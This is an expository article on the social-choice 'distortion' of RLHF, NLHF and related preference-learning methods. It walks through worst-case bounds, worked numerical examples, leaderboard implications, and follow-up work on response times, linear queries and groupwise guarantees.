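U(best) / U(NLHF) ≤ L/ℓ = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

At β ≈ 4.6, L is 0.25 and ℓ is about 0.107, which gives 2.34 again.

The proof uses little about the KL limit beyond the fact that mixing two permitted policies gives another permitted policy, so it also covers other measures of drift. It works for any comparison distribution μ (the probabilities with which responses are drawn to be shown to people) that gives every pair some chance of appearing. Developers usually penalize KL divergence instead of capping it. The guarantee still holds in that case, but the trained policy is compared with the best policy that has moved no further from the reference policy than it has.

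### RLHF without a KL limit

Without a KL limit, RLHF puts all its probability on the winner of the Borda count, with each rival weighted by how often μ draws it. Gölz and colleagues show that RLHF's distortion is then at most the square of the NLHF limit, so it is at most of order β². The limit is squared because the Borda count compares both its winner and the best response with a typical response drawn from μ, rather than with each other, so the proof has to use the straight-line argument twice.

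They also prove a lower bound, which approaches β as β grows. For β ≈ 4.6, the two formulas put RLHF's distortion between about 3.1 and 5.5. (Alipour and Goyal later reduced the upper bound to about β.) The following population comes close to the lower figure:

| Share of users | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18.7% | 0.57 | 1 | 0 |
| 14.5% | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 66.8% | 0 | 0 | just over 0.1 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.08 |

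Responses a and b split their comparisons evenly, and c very narrowly beats b. If nearly every comparison involves b, that win gives c the highest Borda count, although a is about three times as good as c. Response a would beat c in 58% of direct comparisons, but the developer rarely compares the two.

The same bounds apply to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model, because DPO is equivalent to RLHF in this idealized setting. All these bounds describe worst cases, so NLHF's lower distortion doesn't mean it would satisfy users better than RLHF in every population.

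### RLHF with a KL limit

With a KL limit, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially in β. For example, suppose β is 10 and there are three responses, a, b and c. A minority of 0.02% of users value b at 1 and the other two at 0. Everyone else values c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0. The average value is about 0.1 for a and about 0.0002 for b, so a is about 500 times as good as b.

Suppose that μ draws a and b with probability 0.00001 each and c the rest of the time. The reward model then learns about a and b almost entirely from how often they beat c, which is very rarely:

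| | Minority's contribution | Majority's contribution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| a beats c | 0.0100% | 0.0123% | 0.0223% |
| b beats c | 0.0200% | 0.0045% | 0.0245% |

The majority rarely makes the mistake of picking a or b over c, and does so only slightly more often for a. The minority always prefers b to c but is indifferent between a and c, which is enough to give b a higher score than a. Direct comparisons of a and b would correct this, since a wins 73% of the time, but that pair comes up about once in five billion comparisons.

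None of this would matter if the model could simply give c. So the example uses a reference policy that splits its responses between a and b and almost never gives c, with a KL limit that lets the model choose freely between a and b but not move to c. RLHF then chooses b, and users get about one five-hundredth of the satisfaction they could have had. NLHF's distortion at β = 10 is at most about 5. (The preprint's sketch of this proof drops a minus sign in the minority's size, which should be of order e^(−β).)

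For the loss to come near 500 with these numbers and a KL limit of ln 2, the reference policy must give c with a probability of roughly 10^(−400) or less. The fitted score of c is about 8.3 above that of b, while b is only about 0.07 above a, so RLHF will use its KL allowance to make c more likely unless c is extremely rare under the reference policy. If the reference policy gave c one time in a million, the best permitted policy would be only about 1.1 times as good as RLHF's. The theorem is correct, since it allows any reference policy, but this example is weak evidence that deployed models lose anywhere near this much satisfaction.

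The guarantee for NLHF is hard to apply in the same example because it assumes that the developer knows the win rate of every pair, including the one that appears once in five billion comparisons. Gölz and colleagues also give a version for finite data, but its error term grows as the rarest responses become rarer. A developer could train a model to predict the missing win rates, but this could introduce new errors.

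The mismatch between μ and the reference policy causes most of the loss, because c dominates the comparisons but the model can hardly ever produce it. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues later confirmed in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that this mismatch causes the exponential loss.

### When the pairs are correlated

The results so far assume that the two responses in a pair are drawn independently from μ. If the developer can instead favor particular pairs, RLHF's distortion has no upper bound for every value of β, even without a KL limit.

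The proof uses three equal groups of users and a chain of responses. Each new response takes everything away from the group that liked the previous one most and gives a little less than half of that amount to each of the other two groups. Two groups gain and one loses, so the new response narrowly wins the comparison, but its average utility is lower. With β = 5, the chain begins like this:

| Response | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average | Wins against the previous one |
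|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | |
| 2 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 51% |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 52% |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.27 | 55% |

If the developer almost always compares neighbors in the chain, every response gets a higher score than the one before it. RLHF then picks the last response, whose average utility approaches zero as the chain gets longer. Comparing distant responses would reveal the problem, since response 1 beats response 4 about 56% of the time. NLHF's bound still holds under this sampling because it depends on the win rates, and how often a pair is compared affects only how much data is needed to estimate them.

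### Leaderboards

The results also apply to rankings of language models. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users enter a prompt, see responses from two anonymous models and pick the one they prefer. The site fits one Bradley–Terry score per model, as RLHF fits one score per response. Gölz and colleagues therefore conclude that the top-ranked model could be about β times less useful, on average across users and tasks, than another model on the list.

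Correlated pairs are a particular concern because Chatbot Arena deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often. Some ways of choosing the pairs could make the gap in usefulness unbounded. Gölz and colleagues don't show that the site has misranked any model, and they leave open whether maximal lotteries or Copeland's rule would rank models better.

### What the 2025 paper left open

The biggest question Gölz and colleagues could not answer was RLHF's distortion when μ equals the reference policy, as it does if people compare responses sampled from the model before preference training. The lower bound of about β still applies, but the exponential example does not. This case is hard because under a KL limit the size of the differences between scores matters as well as their order, and the Borda theorem describes only the order.

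Gölz and colleagues also analyze one prompt at a time and let each response have its own score. Real reward models have to generalize to new prompts and responses, and Ge and colleagues found that even unanimous preferences can be reversed when they do. Low distortion in the single-prompt setting doesn't prevent such reversals. Gölz and colleagues leave generalization as an open question, along with whether a little more information from each user could beat the lower bound.

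Distortion measures only average utility, so a response worth 0.5 to every user counts as equal to one worth 1 to half of them and 0 to the rest. Gölz and colleagues call a high average necessary but not sufficient for serving a diverse population, and suggest extending the framework to measure fairness.

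## How researchers received and revised the distortion result

Gölz and colleagues presented their paper as a poster in the main track of NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. Since then, most of the response has come in other research papers. In a June 2026 survey, Halpern and colleagues, none of whom worked on the original paper, based their discussion of lost welfare on it. Two of the five theorems they state, RLHF's bounds without a KL limit and NLHF's guarantee, come from the paper. The exponential bound for RLHF with a KL limit is not among the five.

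Others cite the paper as a reason to look beyond RLHF. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, list it among works on RLHF's undesirable properties, such as giving minorities too little weight. The distortion result concerns average utility, though, and either a minority or the majority can lose out. In the example behind the exponential bound, RLHF picks a response that 0.02% of users love over one that is better for everybody else.

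### Is RLHF exponentially bad?

That example depended on a mismatch between μ and the reference policy, and Gölz and colleagues left open how bad RLHF is when the two are the same. Oko and colleagues, including Haghtalab, who was also an author of the earlier paper, answered that question at ICML 2026.

They study RLHF with reward clipping, which truncates the fitted scores before the language model is trained on them. Let B be an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability under μ to its probability under the reference policy. In what they call a representative regime of KL regularization, the worst-case distortion is of order βB, up to logarithmic factors. When μ equals the reference policy, it is of order β. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) add that this second result holds when the two responses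 in each pair are independent draws, β is at least 1, and the developer has unlimited comparisons.

So disagreement among users isn't enough to make RLHF exponentially bad. The original theorem is still correct, but its exponential result also requires a large mismatch. Oko and colleagues describe the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

It is less clear what counts as extreme for a language model. B is a logarithm, so it stays small for single choices. If μ makes a response a million times more likely than the reference policy does, the log ratio is only about 14. But the probability of a long response is the product of its words' probabilities. Suppose a developer reuses comparisons of responses that another model wrote, and that model was twice as likely as the reference policy to choose each word of a 200-word response. The log ratio for that response is 200 ·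 ln 2, or about 139. Two models that write fairly similarly could therefore have a large B, although a large B doesn't necessarily mean a large loss.

Several of the 2025 results are unaffected:

- The limit of about β/2 for any method that sees one comparison per user applies to clipped RLHF too.
- NLHF still attains that limit exactly, whatever the mismatch. When μ matches the reference policy, its advantage over clipped RLHF shrinks to at most a constant factor.
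- RLHF's distortion can still be unbounded when the developer favors particular pairs, because the new result for matching distributions assumes independent draws.

The results for leaderboards also still hold, since a leaderboard has no reference policy. Khalaf and colleagues addressed leaderboards in their ICML 2026 work on using maximal lotteries to rank models.

### Learning how much people care

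The β/2 limit exists because a choice reveals too little about how strongly someone feels. Researchers have tried to get around it by making stronger assumptions about people or by collecting more information from them.

In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) keep the usual data and assume that utilities are symmetric around the average, so for everyone who values a response at 0.3 above its average, someone else values it at 0.3 below. The deviations then cancel, so the response with the higher average utility wins more than half of its comparisons with the other. The developer only has to learn which response wins more often. The sign estimator therefore fits scores that agree with as many individual choices as possible, regardless of the size of the gaps between scores.

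The ordinary Bradley–Terry fit can go wrong even under this assumption. Aouad and colleagues show that, with linear scores and normally distributed features, it produces a weighted average of people's preferences in which the weight depends on how variable someone's choices are. On a given comparison, someone who chooses at random contributes 0.25 to their weight, and someone who picks the same response 99% of the time contributes about 0.01. (They add that the influence of people with extremely strong preferences falls to zero. This is a mistake. The weight shrinks in proportion to the strength of the preference, so the influence levels off.)

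They tested the method on simulated people calibrated to real users, without imposing symmetry. Compared with standard RLHF, it reduced the angle between the fitted preferences and the true average from 63° to 41°, and the share of pairs ranked differently from the population average from 12% to 8%. The guaranteed error shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes eight times as many comparisons.

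Symmetry rules out the most troublesome cases, where a few people care a lot and many care a little. The paper's motivating example is one of them. Suppose utilities can be negative and β is 1. If 70% of users value an option at 1, the other 30% value it at −4, and everyone values the alternative at 0, the option averages −0.5 but wins 51.7% of comparisons. RLHF picks it, and so would the sign estimator, because the estimator follows the majority of choices.

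In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) instead choose the questions more carefully. They return to linear social choice, where each person's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features. They assume that each person's weight vector has length 1 and that, for any direction in feature space, the developer can find two responses that differ in that direction. One comparison per person is then enough to find the response with the highest average utility.

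To see why, suppose the developer draws directions uniformly at random, flips the sign of each direction whose answer was "no", and averages the results. For each person, the expected result points the same way as their weights and has the same length as everyone else's. Averaging over people therefore gives a fixed multiple of the average weights, which is all the developer needs.

The two assumptions explain why this result doesn't contradict the β/2 limit. Giving every list the same length means that everyone cares equally strongly overall. Someone who barely distinguishes between the responses to one prompt must therefore care about something else, and the developer is free to ask about it. Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik had earlier studied distortion in the same linear setting, and the 2026 paper reports that a fixed dataset, which doesn't let the developer choose what to ask, can't guarantee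 average utility within any constant factor of the best.

One comparison per person still can't show how unequally a response treats people. Suppose half the people in one population have weights (1, 0) and half have (−1, 0), while in another population half have (0, 1) and half have (0, −1). A response with features (1, 0) sharply divides the first population and leaves the second indifferent. But any single comparison splits both populations evenly, as long as nobody is indifferent between the options. Asking each person about two directions, (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), distinguishes the populations, because everyone in the first gives the same answer twice and everyone in the second gives two different answers.

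Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person identify the entire distribution of weights. A developer could then maximize average utility minus a penalty for its spread, which would address the objection that distortion ignores inequality. This requires knowing which answers came from the same person, and preference datasets usually discard that information. A single comparison also works if the person also reports whether their preference is strong, which many datasets already record.

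None of this refutes the 2025 theorem about several comparisons per user, which covers only methods that rarely choose a Condorcet loser.

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, propose recording how long people take to choose. They use the drift-diffusion model, a standard model of decisions in psychology. A person comparing x with y accumulates noisy evidence, which drifts at a speed v equal to the difference in utility. The person picks x when the evidence reaches a boundary b, and y when it reaches −b. The chance of picking x is σ(2bv), so this is the Bradley–Terry model with β = 2b. But it also predicts the average decision time,

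(b/v) · tanh(bv),

which is shorter when the preference is stronger.

We can apply this to the population behind the β/2 limit. There, 18.7% of users value response a at 1 and all others at 0, the rest value a at 0 and all others at 0.1, and every comparison splits evenly. With β ≈ 4.6, the minority takes 2.3 units of time on average to compare a with another response, and the majority takes 5.2. People who choose a therefore take 4.1 units on average, while people who choose the other response take 5.2. This difference suggests that some of a's supporters care a great deal.

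Echenique and colleagues weight each choice according to its response time, so that the weighted choices average out to the true average difference in utility. Each person needs to make only one anonymous choice. The weight depends on b, which they estimate from how rarely people answer very quickly. In simulations and on data from an earlier experiment about choices over time, their method did as well as one given the true b. A method that used only the choices stopped improving as the data grew.

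The main assumption is that everyone shares the same boundary. If some people are just more cautious, their slowness looks like indifference. Reading time is another problem, since someone comparing two long chatbot answers may spend most of the time reading. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for both problems, but neither dataset involved chatbot responses, and standard preference datasets don't record response times.

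### Groups within the average

NLHF's guarantee covers the average across the whole population, so a policy that meets it can still serve some groups, such as users over 60, badly. Brodkey and colleagues extend the guarantee to every group on a list that the developer writes in advance.

If the groups don't overlap, the developer can run NLHF separately on each. But a user who is over 60, a parent and a programmer belongs to three groups and can receive only one policy. Training a separate policy for every combination of groups quickly becomes impossible, since 20 groups can have about a million combinations.

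Their method, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), keeps one policy and one weight for each group. When a user arrives, it mixes the policies of that user's groups according to the weights and draws one response from the mixture and another at random. The user chooses between them. GLHF then moves each of those groups' policies toward the winner and away from the loser, and gives more weight to the policies that had favored the winner over the loser more strongly than the mixture did. The final policy averages the mixtures from all rounds and depends on a new user's groups.

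With enough data, no single permitted policy beats GLHF's on average within any listed group. The argument that Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang used for NLHF then applies to each group separately, so every group gets the same optimal bound of about β/2, measured against the best single policy for that group. The number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but a group that makes up 5% of users requires about 20 times as many comparisons in total as the whole population does.

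The bound can't be improved in general, because group membership might reveal nothing about preferences. When it does reveal something, GLHF can do much better. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favorite response and the KL limit allows the model to always give it, the group's distortion approaches 1. The whole population's distortion can even fall below 1. Suppose half of users value only response x and the other half value only y. Any single policy for all users has an average utility of 0.5, but using a separate policy for each half can raise the average to 1.

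Brodkey and colleagues tested this on ratings of four coffees from 3,369 participants in the Great American Coffee Taste Test. They rescaled the ratings to serve as utilities and simulated one comparison per person in the training data, with the higher-rated coffee always winning. The learner received only the comparisons and the group memberships. The six overlapping groups were everyone and five groups defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. The reference policy served each coffee equally often, and the KL limit prevented a policy from serving any one coffee more than about 73% of the time. They measured distortion using the ratings of people outside the training data.

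A second study used six answers to the question of why the sky is blue. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, rated them while playing sixteen different personas. The table gives the distortion for whichever group fared worst, averaged over many runs:

| Method | Coffee | Sky answers |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF with everyone in one group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| NLHF | 1.28 | 1.36 |
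| Untrained reference policy | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee study, the worst-served group under NLHF could have had 28% more satisfaction from its own best policy, compared with 8% under GLHF. The single-group version of GLHF did almost as badly as NLHF, so most of the improvement came from using group membership. The untrained policy also beat NLHF for the worst-served group. Training for the average raised satisfaction overall but lowered it for several groups.

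These results are weak evidence about the theorem. When the higher-rated coffee always wins, β is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. The results were similar at β = 4 (1.09 for GLHF and 1.27 for NLHF in the coffee study), but there was still too little data for a meaningful guarantee. With about 3,000 comparisons, the formula allows a rival policy to beat GLHF's by a margin of up to about 0.85 across the whole population, where 1 would mean winning every time. GLHF did far better than its guarantee. The size of the gap between methods also depends on the groups. Brodkey and colleagues chose the coffee groups by judgment after looking at part of the data, and they included some groups whose tastes differed from the average.

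Wojtowicz and colleagues protect people more directly, by maximizing average utility subject to a limit on how much any person or group may lose. They assume linear utilities and summarize a model's behavior in a single vector. Multiplying this vector by a person's weights gives that person's gain or loss, so each limit becomes a linear constraint. The developer must first know the preferences of each person or group, which pooled anonymous comparisons don't provide.

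Kim and colleagues have a different aim, which they call population-proportional alignment. Brodkey and colleagues describe it as seeking one shared policy that represents groups with different favorite responses in proportion to their size, while limiting what anyone can gain by misreporting their preferences. Suppose 60% of users value only x and 40% value only y. Without a KL limit, NLHF always gives x, and average utility is 0.6. A proportional policy gives x 60% of the time and y 40% of the time, which lowers the average to 0.52. The proportional policy therefore scores worse on distortion, although the 40% sometimes get the response they want.
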